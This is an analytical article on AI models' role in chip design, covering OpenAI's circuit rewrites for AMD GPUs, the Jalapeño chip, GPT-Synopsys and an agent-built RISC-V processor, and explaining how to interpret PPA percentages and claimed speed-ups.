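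In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo had AI agents develop a small processor on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit. One change, meant to avoid needless copying between registers, proved too slow after layout. At the target clock speed of 130 MHz, a cycle lasts 7.68 nanoseconds, and the new path exceeded this by 0.291 nanoseconds. The agents redesigned the change by moving some data out of the instruction queue into its own small memory. The final processor includes that revision and meets its timing target with 0.003 nanoseconds to spare.

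### A processor that slowed down after 237 rounds

The same study, a preprint released in October 2026, also shows how a short performance test can mislead. A human set the goals, proposed general directions and approved the work, while the agents wrote the RTL. GPT models or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the agents in some configurations, and a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba did the implementation and analysis.

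They began with a simple processor that completes one instruction per cycle and ended with one that can handle three at a time and start them out of order, as soon as their inputs are available. The new processor scored 5.61 per megahertz on CoreMark, a standard test program for small processors, compared with 1.36 for the first version. The new score is 12% above the published result for NaxRiscv, a well-known open design, though the new processor uses more than twice as much of the FPGA's logic and the test conditions differed.

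CoreMark repeats the same work many times. The agents ran 10 iterations in a simulator for a quick diagnosis and 8,000 on the FPGA for a proper measurement. At one point they improved the processor's branch prediction, which guesses which instructions it will need next. The modified processor used fewer cycles than its predecessor over 10 iterations but 9.98% more over 8,000.

From iteration 2 to iteration 237, the modified processor used 2.62% fewer cycles than the old one. At iteration 238 it became slower and stayed slower, using 10.29% more cycles than the old one from iteration 239 to iteration 2,000.

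The cause was in another predictor, which decides when the processor may read from memory. An out-of-order processor often reads a value before earlier instructions have finished writing to memory. This saves time, but if one of those instructions writes to the same address, the processor has read an outdated value and must repeat the read. After such a repeat, the predictor stored a value, 7, that made the read wait for older writes in future. The predictor updated that value only after a repeat, and a read that always waited never had to be repeated, so the value stayed at 7 permanently. The waiting reads also occupied places in a queue that other memory instructions needed.

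The agents tried clearing the predictor's entry after a repeat instead of storing 7, and the sudden slowdown disappeared in a test of 400 iterations. They also ran the new version's program on the old processor for 300 iterations and saw no slowdown, which ruled out a difference in the program as the cause.

Simulation could also have revealed the problem, but more slowly. An agent rejected the modified processor after two runs on the FPGA, and the full simulation gave the same cycle count more than three hours later. When Itoh and Kadomoto timed both methods on the final design, 8,000 iterations took 3.91 hours in simulation and 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to configure it. Of the 29 candidates recorded for the three changes that went into the final processor, the agents simulated 27, implemented 6 for the FPGA and ran 2 on it.

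Itoh and Kadomoto did not test OpenAI's work, and a small processor on an FPGA is very different from a GPU. The fault only slowed the processor, which still calculated the right results. A rewrite that a tool has proved equivalent in every cycle can't cause this kind of slowdown at the same clock speed, because the rest of the chip receives the same signals at the same times. Many of the AMD changes may be rewrites of that kind. The risk is greater when a rewrite is allowed to change the timing, particularly in circuits for control and data movement, which the models also edited.

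AMD has the equipment to test for long-run problems before manufacture. Synopsys (2026) reports that AMD used Synopsys's ZeBu emulators, large machines that imitate a chip much faster than a software simulator can, while developing the MI455X GPU. AMD used them to test parts of the GPU, develop software for the whole chip, and run many of its performance workloads. Neither AMD nor OpenAI has said whether the rewritten circuits went through similar tests.

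### Tape-out and bring-up

Before tape-out, engineers run final checks on the complete layout, including timing and equivalence, so the AMD changes in the taped-out design must have fitted into a layout that AMD considered ready to manufacture. This is stronger evidence than a good synthesis report for one block. It doesn't show how much of the improvement remained, because a change could lose half its saving during layout and still pass every check.

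| Stage | What it establishes | AMD GPU changes | Jalapeño changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour checks | The new circuit matches the old one, within the limits of the method and its assumptions | Passed with Synopsys tools; methods not published | Methods not published |
| Synthesis | Cell area and first estimates of speed and power | PPA assessed with Synopsys tools | Area savings published |
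| Layout and timing | The circuit meets its clock with real wires | Implied for the changes that reached tape-out | Implied by tape-out |
| Tape-out | Engineers consider the whole design ready to manufacture | Some changes | Passed in late 2025 |
| Bring-up | The manufactured circuit works | No result published by early December 2026 | Passed |

The AMD changes meant for later GPU versions have not reached tape-out, as far as the public record shows, and neither company has reported a tape-out that includes the CPU changes.

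Jalapeño has gone furthest, and people outside OpenAI have seen it work. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe visiting OpenAI's laboratories at the company's invitation and running their own benchmark on the chip. In August 2026, OpenAI published results for three large language models and reported that the chip, rated at 700 watts, drew at most 550 watts in sustained use. A serious fault in the multipliers would have ruined those models' output.

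A rare fault might not have shown up in use. Language models tolerate small arithmetic errors, so an occasional wrong last digit could go unnoticed for a long time. Intel's Pentium processor was already on sale in 1994 when a mathematician found that it gave slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion random divisions. For such faults, a proof before tape-out is better evidence than months of successful use. Bring-up is better at finding problems that equivalence checks don't cover, such as a weak power supply or a wire that is slower than the timing software predicted.

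In August, OpenAI was still carrying out production qualification, the tests that show whether a chip can be made and run reliably in large numbers. It planned to start using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026.

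## What the engineers did and what the models did

According to public statements about the AMD project, OpenAI's models rewrote circuits, and AMD put some of the rewrites into a design that it sent for manufacture. Neither company has said much about who did the work in between. OpenAI describes the project as "the same approach" it took with Jalapeño, so its fuller account of that chip is a reasonable guide.

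The table separates what OpenAI or AMD has stated about the AMD work, according to press accounts, from what is only likely.

| Task | Stated | Likely, but not stated | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the blocks | The models worked on key IP blocks | AMD chose them, with advice from OpenAI | How many blocks the models failed to improve |
| Setting constraints | Nothing | AMD's engineers set them | Whether a rewrite could change a block's timing |
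| Proposing a rewrite | OpenAI's models did this | Engineers suggested some directions | Whose ideas led to the largest gains |
| Writing the RTL | OpenAI's models did this | Engineers edited some of the code | How much they edited |
| Running the tools | The tools came from Synopsys | Models started most of the runs | Whose computers the tools ran on |
| Reading the reports | Nothing | Models read most of them, and engineers read the final ones | How often engineers stepped in |
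| Rejecting candidates | Nothing | Automatic checks rejected most, and engineers rejected some of the rest | How many failed |
| Integrating a change | AMD built some changes into a design and put others into files for later versions | AMD's engineers did the work | How long it took |
| Approving it for manufacture | AMD sent the design to the factory | AMD's engineers and managers decided | What evidence they asked for |

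Lisa Su credited engineers at both companies, so OpenAI seems to have supplied people as well as models. Press accounts don't give the number of engineers, the amount of compute or the number of failed attempts. For Jalapeño, Greg Brockman spoke of pouring compute into the search but didn't say how much.

### The work around a rewrite

AMD's engineers were in the best position to choose the blocks. They know how much area and power each block uses in the finished layout, which blocks the chip repeats thousands of times, and which ones they already plan to replace in the next generation.

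Somebody then has to set the constraints that a rewrite must meet. Suppose a block has a clock cycle of 500 picoseconds. Its inputs arrive 120 picoseconds after the clock tick because they first pass through logic in a neighbouring block. Its outputs have to be ready 80 picoseconds before the next tick because they have further to travel. That leaves 300 picoseconds for the block's own logic. If an engineer mistakenly enters an input delay of 60 picoseconds instead of 120, the tools will allow 360 for the logic, and a model may use all of it to save area. The new circuit will pass every check on the block and still be up to 60 picoseconds too slow in the chip.

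Timing checks on the full layout would catch the mistake, but only after engineers had spent time on a useless change. A model given only one block can't find the mistake, because the correct number depends on the neighboring circuit. AMD's engineers have that information, so they probably set the constraints or at least checked them.

The models wrote the new RTL, but engineers may have suggested what to change. An engineer might have told a model to look for multipliers that are never busy at the same time, or given it a list of ideas the team had never got round to trying. In the University of Tokyo's processor project, a human proposed general directions and AI agents wrote all the RTL. OpenAI could describe any of these arrangements as models rewriting circuits.

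Models probably also started many of the tool runs and read the results, because having a person copy each report into a chat window would have slowed the search badly. Connecting models directly to the tools was also common practice by the autumn of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, a press release republished by Design & Reuse, a website for chip designers.

The engineers' workload depended on how many candidates the automatic checks removed. Suppose the models produce 10,000 candidates and an engineer needs two hours to review each one that survives. If the checks remove 99%, 100 are left and the review takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. If they remove 90%, it takes 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's time. The companies could reduce this by reviewing only the candidates with the largest savings. Without figures for any of this, we can't tell how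 much labour the models saved AMD overall.

To integrate a rewritten block, engineers have to put it back into the full design, rerun the checks on everything it touches and fit it into the layout. They may also have to update tests that refer to registers the rewrite removed. Models could have helped with much of this. The decision to manufacture was AMD's, because it would have borne the cost of a faulty chip.

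### OpenAI, Broadcom and Jalapeño

In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI said it had designed the Jalapeño chip from scratch, while Broadcom contributed silicon implementation and networking technology. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, contributed expertise in circuit boards, racks and complete systems.

Silicon implementation usually means the work from finished RTL to tape-out, including layout and timing. A partner such as Broadcom often also supplies ready-made circuits that connect the chip to memory and other chips. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how it and Broadcom divided the work.

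According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design with "some help" from Broadcom. That probably understates Broadcom's role. OpenAI listed Broadcom's implementation expertise as one of three reasons for the short schedule, along with developing the hardware and software together and using its own models. Layout is also a large share of the work on any advanced chip, and Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip.

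The models' published circuit improvements were in the RTL, so they came before most of Broadcom's work. OpenAI's team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL, and a late change can force layout engineers to redo some of their work. Some of the models' late improvements may therefore have made extra work for Broadcom's engineers. Neither company has said whether models also helped with the layout.

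OpenAI has become bolder in describing what AI did on OpenAI's side of the work. In June it said that models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". In August it used a heading that began "We used AI to design the chip", but claimed less in the text beneath. There it said that the models explored different implementations, shortened the loops of design, measurement and verification, and helped with optimising the arithmetic circuits and with bring-up. These are all ways of helping a design team, and OpenAI did not say that a model chose the architecture. Its head of hardware said that "we" had optimised the architecture around the needs of frontier models, using insights from OpenAI's researchers.

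SemiAnalysis took the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. It also pointed to OpenAI's spending, pragmatic design decisions and strong team. Since all of these were present at once, the schedule can't show how much the models contributed.

The models have done more of the work since the chip came back from the factory. Every AI model that runs on Jalapeño needs kernels, small programs that each carry out one part of the model's calculation. OpenAI designed the chip so that engineers can describe what a kernel must do and which data has to move, and AI can then work out which parts of the chip do what, and when. Using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the team got three open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) running at high performance within two months, though none was in the original plan.

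For selected parts of one of these, OpenAI's own GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels by human experts. OpenAI didn't say how long the experts had spent on theirs. A kernel is also much easier to hand over to AI than a circuit, because an engineer can replace a slow or faulty kernel the same afternoon.

The companies divided the work differently on the AMD project. AMD does its own layout, so one company could carry a change from RTL to tape-out, but OpenAI's engineers were working on another company's design. On Jalapeño, the team that made a multiplier produce its result a cycle earlier could also change the circuits that used the result. At AMD, the people responsible for those neighbouring circuits would have had to agree to the change partway through their own schedule. This probably favoured rewrites that didn't change a block's external timing, which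 are also easier to prove equivalent.

### How AMD describes its own use of AI

AMD used AI in chip design before this project. In November 2023, Synopsys (2023) named AMD, Intel and Microsoft as early collaborators on generative AI for its design tools. The first product, Synopsys.ai Copilot, was an assistant that engineers could question in ordinary language. It ran on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to Evertiq's *Synopsys to apply GenAI to design process for semiconductors*. So some AMD engineers may have been using OpenAI's models at work three years before the GPU results.

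In January 2026 the World Economic Forum gave AMD and Synopsys an award for their use of AI. In Synopsys's announcement (2026), AMD's Brian Amick said that Synopsys's AI was reducing design time and making AMD's engineers more productive. He mentioned two kinds of AI, reinforcement learning and copilots. In chip design, reinforcement learning usually means software that tries many settings of the layout tools and learns which ones work best. Amick described agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own, as the "next frontier". He gave no numbers, and a customer is unlikely to criticize a supplier in the supplier's own press release.

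At its Advancing AI event in July, AMD said Codex and other agentic tools were helping to write GPU code. The work covered Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages, as well as the compiler toolkit LLVM and AMD's ROCm software. This is similar to the kernel work on Jalapeño. If the "less than five months" ended with the November announcement, the circuit project started in late June at the earliest, so it may already have been under way when the event took place.

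AMD's own accounts suggest that it uses AI in fairly ordinary ways, to tune tools, answer questions and write software. AI had probably already helped with the circuits that OpenAI's models improved, so the gains don't measure the difference between engineers with AI and engineers without it.

### GPT-Synopsys

On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the AMD results, Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement to develop GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model for chip design. It is meant to operate Synopsys's tools as an expert engineer would. The AMD project probably used general-purpose models, since much of its work must have come before the announcement.

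A model that is expert in a tool differs from one that can only start it mostly in how it responds to the results. In the earlier timing example, a path was 20 picoseconds too slow after routing because its wires had become longer. A model with a general knowledge of circuits might rewrite the logic to remove a gate, which would save 30 picoseconds but require engineers to verify the block again. An expert model would see from the report that the wires caused the delay and would first try moving the gates closer together, which leaves the RTL unchanged.

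According to the full release on Design & Reuse, engineers will give GPT-Synopsys an objective, such as better PPA, timing closure (getting every path in the layout to meet its clock) or verification closure (testing until the team is satisfied that the tests cover the design). Agents will then run the tools, interpret the results, make changes and repeat until they have a verified result for an engineer to review. The model would take over every step in the table above from proposing a rewrite to rejecting candidates. People would still set the objective and decide whether to accept the result.

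This goes well beyond what OpenAI has reported for AMD. Timing and verification closure take up much of the schedule on a large chip, so a model that was good at them could save more time than one that only shrinks multipliers. The companies have published no results for either task.

GPT-Synopsys will run on computers that OpenAI hosts, and customers will be able to connect it to their own agent software. They will buy the computing, the model and the tool licences as one package, and the two companies will share the revenue. The package makes sense because EDA firms commonly charge by the number of copies of a tool that run at once. An engineer who runs one synthesis job at a time needs one licence, but a model that tries 200 versions of a block in parallel may need 200. Under an ordinary contract, a customer could run out of licences before running out of computing power.

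OpenAI will also license Synopsys's tools to develop the model. Presumably the model will practise on real design tasks and learn from the tools' results, although the companies haven't described the training.

Because OpenAI hosts the service, customers have to send it some of their most valuable secrets. The companies say they will encrypt customers' data in storage and in transit and will not train the model on it. Customers can set how long the service keeps their data, control who can use it, and audit its use. These are sensible protections, but a chip company may want more. OpenAI is developing the second generation of Jalapeño and planning a third, so it would be handling designs from companies whose chips compete with its own. Encryption in storage doesn't determine which OpenAI employees could see a design while the model is working on it. AMD has evidently found terms it can accept,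 but it has a much closer relationship with OpenAI than most chip companies do.

The announcement gave no release date and mentioned only "early technology engagements" with leading chip companies. GPT-Synopsys does not seem to have gone on general sale by early December 2026, though a release to a few customers might never become public.

### Which tasks are hardest to hand over

Synopsys and OpenAI plan to keep an engineer at the end of the process. Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys's chief executive, said design had to become dramatically faster without giving up "first-time-right silicon", chips that work the first time a factory makes them.

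Rewrites are among the easiest tasks to hand over to models because tools can score them quickly. Constraints are harder because a wrong constraint makes the score wrong, as with the 60 missing picoseconds. Architecture is harder still because no design tool can check a prediction of what language models will need years later.

People who expect full automation can reasonably argue that models could set the constraints too. The engineer who enters 120 picoseconds gets that number from the neighbouring block, and a model with access to the whole chip could look it up as well, probably with fewer errors. Much of what looks like human judgement in chip design may be knowledge of this kind, which a model lacks only because nobody has given it the files. Synopsys is already moving in this direction, and at the start of October it announced a range of "long-horizon agents" for autonomous engineering.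 OpenAI has tested whether its models can design a small processor from a written specification.

The reply works less well for approval. An engineer who signs off a design relies mostly on reports from tools, and a model can read those reports as well as a person can. But AMD would bear the cost of a missed fault, and OpenAI and Synopsys have not said they would share it. As long as AMD carries that risk, it will probably want its own people to decide, even if a model becomes better at spotting faults than they are.

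## What a 14% gain in power, performance and area means

OpenAI reported its best AMD result as a single percentage, although power, performance and area are separate quantities with different units. 雷峰网 and 快科技 point out that OpenAI gave no breakdown. It also gave no formula, so outsiders can't tell whether the best block got smaller, ran faster, used less power, or did a little of each.

### Trading one quantity for another

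Designers can usually improve one of the three at the expense of another. Power and speed are linked because a circuit uses energy whenever a signal changes between 0 and 1. *Multi-objective Optimisation of Digital Circuits based on Cell Mapping* (2021) gives the equation for this switching power:

power = ½ × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency × activity

Capacitance measures how much charge a gate has to move to change its output, and activity measures how often the output changes. Layout software also counts the power used inside the gates and the leakage, a small current that flows even when nothing switches.

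At a fixed voltage, a 5% faster clock uses 5% more switching power. But gates often need a higher voltage to keep up with a faster clock, and switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage. If clock speed and voltage both rise by 5%, switching power rises by about 16%.

Suppose a rewrite shortens a block's slowest path enough for the clock to run 8% faster. AMD could use the extra speed, or it could keep the old clock and lower the voltage until the gates slow down enough to use up the spare time. If that means lowering the voltage by 7%, switching power falls by nearly 14%. The same rewrite therefore gives a gain of 8% or nearly 14%, depending on how AMD uses it. In practice many blocks share one voltage supply, so AMD could lower the voltage only if the other blocks also had time to spare. Otherwise it could use smaller, slower gates to save area.

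### Merging three numbers into one

Engineers often combine the three quantities by multiplying them. Power times delay gives the energy for one operation, and its inverse is performance per watt. Multiplying by delay again gives the energy-delay product, which puts more weight on speed, as *Automated and Holistic Co-design of Neural Networks and ASICs* (2024) explains. *Performance Comparison of some Synchronous Adders* (2018) also uses the product of area and delay, and the product of power, delay and area.

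The choice of formula makes a large difference. In an invented example, unrelated to AMD's real figures, a rewritten block uses 5% less power, takes up 5% less area and runs at a 3% faster clock.

| Formula | Calculation | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the three percentages | (5 + 5 + 3) / 3 | 4.3% |
| Performance per watt | 1.03 / 0.95 | 8.4% |
| Performance squared per watt | 1.03² / 0.95 | 11.7% |
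| Reduction in power × area × delay | 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 / 1.03) | 12.4% |
| Performance divided by power × area | 1.03 / (0.95 × 0.95) | 14.1% |

The last row uses the inverse of the formula in the row above it. The example also assumes that the block uses 5% less power while running at the faster clock. If engineers had measured the power at the old clock, switching power would rise by 3% at the new one, and the last row would fall to about 11%.

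A block that is 14% smaller, with the same power and speed, could also produce the 14% figure. A block that is 17% smaller and 5% slower could produce it too, if its power stays the same and the company divides performance by power times area. AMD could not use the slower block if the rest of the chip needed it to run at the old speed.

Combined scores in published work can differ just as much from the individual changes. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130nm Developed by Students* (2026) compares a new cell library with an existing one on a circuit that multiplies matrices. After layout, the new version took up 35% less area and used 39% less energy, but its clock period was 3% longer. The paper multiplies area, energy and clock period together and reports that the product is 59% smaller. Averaging the three changes gives an improvement of about 24%. The paper also lists the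 separate figures, so readers can check the calculation.

One reason to use a single score is that automatic search software has to rank thousands of candidates. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) describes a system that changes both the RTL and the synthesis software to improve one "PPA score". OpenAI's 14% may be a gain in a score of this kind. If so, AMD may have wanted different weights for different blocks, since area matters most in a block that the chip repeats thousands of times, and speed in the block that limits the clock.

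Holding one quantity fixed and reporting the others is clearer. *PROBE3.0* (2023) does this for different ways of supplying power to a circuit. At equal performance, two of them each used 7% to 8% less power than the traditional one, but one saved up to 5% of the area and the other up to 24%.

For GPUs, another good option is to divide both power and area by performance. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) recommends this for work that many circuits can do in parallel, because doubling the hardware can double performance. The results are the energy for each operation and the area needed for a given speed. In the invented example, both fall by about 8%.

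### From the best block to the whole chip

"Up to 14%" describes only the best block, so the average gain could be much smaller or almost as large. If the gains on ten blocks were 14%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 0% and 0%, the average would be 3.8%. "Up to 14%" would be accurate in that case, and also if all ten blocks had improved by 12% to 14%. The best result also tends to rise with the number of attempts, so if the models tried a hundred blocks, one might reach 14% even though the typical gain was small.

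On Jalapeño, the circuits that OpenAI described shrank by about 15% and the whole units by 10% to 13%, which is a fairly small gap. AMD's results may be more uneven, because years of tuning probably left large savings in only a few blocks.

It is also unclear whether the block's 14% improvement is in the design AMD sent for manufacture or among the changes it kept for later versions.

The saving for a whole chip is the block's saving multiplied by the block's share of the chip. If a block fills 20% of the die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) and shrinks by 14%, the saving is 2.8% of the die, but if it fills 5%, the saving is 0.7%. Much of a modern GPU die consists of memory arrays and connections to other chips, which a better multiplier doesn't shrink.

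The same calculation applies to power, except that the complete module also includes memory and other parts that use power. If the block uses 20% of the GPU die's power and the die uses 70% of the module's, a 14% saving in the block cuts the module's power by about 2%.

A gain in speed doesn't scale like this, because the slowest paths still set the clock.

The CPU gains were smaller. 凤凰网科技 reported single-digit gains, which could mean 2% or 9%, and OpenAI may have used a different formula for them. A smaller gain would make sense because CPUs devote more of their circuitry to predicting and reordering instructions, while the savings OpenAI has described in detail are in arithmetic. But the models may also have spent less time working on the CPU design.

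### Compared with a new manufacturing process

Chip companies also improve power, performance and area by moving to a new manufacturing process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes AMD's most advanced chips, publishes the expected gain for each step. Its N5, N3E and N2 processes belong to the 5, 3 and 2 nanometre generations, though these names refer only loosely to physical sizes. Tom's Hardware reports that N2 entered volume production in late 2025 and gives N2's gains over N3E. The chip density for N3E comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*, and the other figures below come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and TSMC's overview of its processes.

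| Step | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | 1.6 times for logic, 1.3 times for a whole chip |
| N3E to N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.15 times for mixed designs, up to 1.2 times for logic |
| N3E to N2P, an improved N2 | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.2 times for logic, 1.15 times for a whole chip |
| N2P to A16 (target) | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | up to 1.10 times for a whole chip |

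The speed and power columns are alternatives. A chip company can take the extra speed, the lower power or part of each.

The gain from N3E to N2, measured as performance / (power × area), depends on whether a company chooses higher speed or lower power. With the upper figures and a density of 1.15 times, choosing speed gives 1.15 × 1.15, a gain of 32%, while choosing lower power gives 1.15 / 0.70, a gain of 64%.

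If OpenAI used this formula, a 14% gain is roughly half of what the new process would give that block on the first choice and a quarter on the second. If the 14% is a saving in area alone, it is slightly more than the 13% the new process saves by fitting 1.15 times as much logic in the same area. Any of these would be a very good result for a few months' work on circuits that already existed. However, a new process improves nearly all the logic on a chip, while the 14% applies to the best block. In the example of a block that fills a fifth of the die, the rewrite saves 2.8% of the die's area and the new process saves 13%.

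AMD can get both kinds of gain by synthesizing a rewritten circuit for a new process, although the best structure for the circuit may differ on that process.

### Compared with tuning a mature design

Engineers who tune a mature design usually hope for much less than 14%. 雷峰网 puts the figure at 1% or 2% without giving a source, but tests on public circuits offer some support. In *CktEvo* (2026), a language model rewrote RTL, and a Synopsys synthesis tool then optimised the original and rewritten code with its strongest settings. The average improvement was only 1.77%. It had been larger with open-source tools, but the commercial tool often turned the old and new code into the same gates. *CktEvo* still describes 1.77% as valuable because margins in industry are tight.

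This average comes from a range of circuits, so it isn't directly comparable with AMD's best block, but it shows how much a result depends on the synthesis tool. *ARES* (2026), which also tests AI agents that rewrite RTL, uses a commercial tool because with a weaker one, the agent would get credit for changes that a better tool makes automatically. The AMD project used Synopsys's tools, so it probably avoided this problem.

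The starting design matters just as much. *PRISM* (2026) reports that GPT-4 on its own improved the circuits in a standard benchmark by an average of 3% in timing and 8% each in area and power. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than OpenAI's current models, so its results suggest that moderate savings are easy to find in circuits that nobody has spent years optimizing.

AMD's heavily optimised baseline therefore makes the 14% more impressive, but it matters what AMD had optimised the block for. Suppose engineers tuned a block for a 2.5 GHz clock, which has a 400-picosecond cycle, and AMD now uses it in a chip that runs at 2.1 GHz. Each cycle now lasts 476 picoseconds, so the block has 19% more time than it was designed for. A model could save a good deal of area by using slower logic, even though the old design was excellent for its original purpose.

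A gain on a mature block also doesn't show that more gains will follow. The models may have found all the large savings on their first pass, or they may find another 14% next year. Results from a second round on the same blocks would help show which is more likely.

### What finished chips could settle

The best test would compare two versions of the same GPU, made with the same process, that differ only in the rewritten circuits. AMD is unlikely to manufacture an old version just for this test, but it may come close to this comparison if it adds the changes it has saved for later to a revision of an existing GPU.

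Area would be the easiest of the three to measure. Firms that take chips apart photograph the die and measure its blocks. If area accounts for most of the gain, a rewritten block should be visibly smaller, but AMD would have to say which block to look at.

To measure power, testers would run both versions at the same clock speed, voltage and temperature, with a program that keeps the rewritten block busy. This would replace the activity level assumed in estimates from design tools. *Multi-objective Optimisation of Digital Circuits based on Cell Mapping*, for example, uses its layout software's default activity of 0.2, but the real figure depends on the program and its data. Testers would also need many chips, because no two are exactly alike. If the power draw of chips of the same design typically varies by 5% around the average, comparing one chip of each version could not reliably reveal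 a 2% saving. With 50 of each version, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1 percentage point, and with 200 of each, to half a point.

Speed is the hardest of the three to measure from outside. Customers can find the whole chip's highest clock speed, but another block may be limiting it. To measure the rewritten block's speed, AMD's engineers would have to test that block's own paths at a fixed voltage.

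Ordinary benchmarks won't show how much the models contributed. OpenAI's measurements of Jalapeño, for example, show how much AI work the chip does per unit of power and how quickly it responds. Those numbers matter most to customers, but they also depend on the chip's memory, architecture and software. If AMD's next GPU is 40% more efficient than the last, the rewritten circuits could account for one percentage point of that gain or five.

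AMD could answer much of the question without waiting for chips. It could publish the area, power and clock speed, before and after layout, for every block the models worked on, including those that didn't improve.

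## What the year of work is measured against

Twelve months of progress in five months is a speed-up of 2.4. OpenAI said its work with AMD took less than five months, which would make the speed-up larger if the year were exact, but the year was only a rough figure. The speed-up could be about 2, if AMD would have needed ten months and the project took nearly five, or 3.1, if AMD would have needed fourteen months and the project took four and a half.

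Greg Brockman's wording, "an additional year", could imply an even higher speed-up. AMD's engineers presumably kept improving the GPU as usual while the models worked. If the models added a year on top of the engineers' five months of progress, the design advanced by 17 months in five, a speed-up of 3.4. Brockman probably didn't choose the word "additional" with this calculation in mind.

All these ratios describe how much the design improved. A design a year ahead has circuits as good as AMD would otherwise have had a year later, but AMD may still launch the GPU on the original date. Neither company has said the work brought a launch forward.

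### What counts as a year of progress

Expressing an improvement as a length of time requires dividing it by a normal rate of progress. OpenAI has not said which rate it used.

AMD's own record on the same blocks would be the most natural baseline. Suppose AMD's engineers usually improve a group of blocks by 4% a year without changing the manufacturing process. If the models improve the same blocks by 4% in five months, that is a year of progress. This reading fits OpenAI's wording best. EconoTimes paraphrases the claim as "about a year of design progress", which compares amounts of improvement without reference to hours worked.

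The year is probably not based on the 14% gain, though. If AMD normally improved a mature block by 2% a year, a 14% gain would be worth more than six and a half years, and 雷峰网 says that even 1% or 2% takes great effort at this stage. If OpenAI did use AMD's past gains, it probably compared them with the average improvement across many blocks, which it has not published.

Alternatively, engineers may have looked at the finished changes and estimated how long they would have needed to make them. According to Briefly, Brockman made this kind of estimate for Jalapeño, saying that human designers would have taken weeks to find the models' optimisations. Such estimates are easy to collect but hard to add up. If twelve changes would each have taken one engineer a month, that is a year of work for one person, but a team of twelve could have finished in a month.

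Hindsight can also make such estimates too low or too high. An engineer who has seen the answer may think it obvious and estimate two weeks, forgetting the dead ends that would have come first. Or the engineer may assume that every step had to happen in sequence, when colleagues could have worked on some of them in parallel.

The gain from one product generation to the next is a much less likely baseline because it is so large. AMD (2025) reported that its MI350 series had improved the energy efficiency of computers for AI training and scientific calculation by 38 times, against a five-year goal of 30 times, or about 2.1 times a year. At that pace, a 14% gain takes a little over two months. AMD (2026) claims that the MI455X produces up to 34 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per second as the MI355X, which came out about a year earlier, at as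 little as one-eighteenth of the cost per token.

Gains of this size come from new manufacturing processes, more and faster memory, smaller number formats, better connections between chips, and software. Rewriting circuits in a few blocks could never match them. It is fairer to assume that OpenAI meant a year of progress in circuit design alone, because the claim would be false by a wide margin if it meant a year of progress in AMD's products.

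### Months, labour and money

A project can finish sooner because more people work on it. Suppose ten AMD engineers would have needed a year, or 120 engineer-months, to make the same improvements. If 20 engineers from the two companies worked with the models for five months, they used 100 engineer-months. The project would then have finished 2.4 times as fast but saved only a sixth of the labour, making each engineer 1.2 times as productive. With 24 engineers, it would have saved no labour at all.

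The result also depends on whose engineers one counts. If only eight of the 20 worked for AMD, AMD used 40 engineer-months instead of 120 and could truthfully say that its engineers had become three times as productive, but OpenAI's 12 engineers would have done the rest of the work. A chip company that bought access to the same models without the OpenAI team might get a much smaller benefit.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of computing. Suppose an engineer costs $25,000 a month, so that the ordinary year costs $3 million in labour and the faster project costs $2.5 million. If the models' computing and extra tool licences added $2 million, the faster project would cost $4.5 million, or 50% more than the ordinary one. AMD might gladly pay the extra $1.5 million to finish sooner, because a better GPU can earn far more than that, but the models would not have made chip design cheaper.

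These sums are invented, and real computing costs could be far lower or higher. The price of running a model of a given ability has also tended to fall quickly, so an expensive search in 2026 might be cheap in 2028.

The speed-up also depends on when the five months started and ended. Before a model could rewrite anything, AMD had to agree to share its RTL, somebody had to set up secure computers and connect the models to the design tools, and engineers had to write down the constraints for each block. After the last rewrite, AMD's engineers still had to fit the changes into the full design. If the set-up took two months, the search four and a half, and the integration one and a half, the whole project would have taken eight months, and the speed-up would be 1.5.

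For a fair comparison, the five months should include integration and checking if the ordinary year does, as a design team's year normally would. This is hard to judge from the reported results because they ended at different stages. Some GPU changes reached tape-out, while the CPU work went only as far as verification.

Some of the set-up is needed only once. If a second project needs no new agreement or connections, the eight months in the example become six and the speed-up rises to 2. A company deciding whether to adopt the method permanently would care more about that figure than the first one.

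### The choice of blocks and the pace over time

Suppose the models work on ten blocks for five months. On three of them they make as much progress as engineers would in a year, and on the other seven they make only two months' worth. The average is five months of progress per block, so over the whole project the models are no faster than engineers. If the company describes only the three good blocks, it can truthfully report a year of progress in five months.

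The year of progress that OpenAI claims could describe only the best part of the work, as the 14% does, though there is no evidence that it does.

A company that chose its blocks beforehand could still mislead itself, though less seriously. AMD had good reason to start with circuits where it expected savings, such as large arithmetic blocks. The speed-up on those blocks is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the GPU.

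The models' pace may also fall after the first pass. Suppose engineers improve a block by 6% a year, while the models improve it by 6% in their first five months, 3% in the next five and 1.5% in the five after that. At first, the models are 2.4 times as fast as the engineers. Over the full 15 months, they gain about 10.5% and the engineers gain 7.5%, so the models are only 1.4 times as fast overall.

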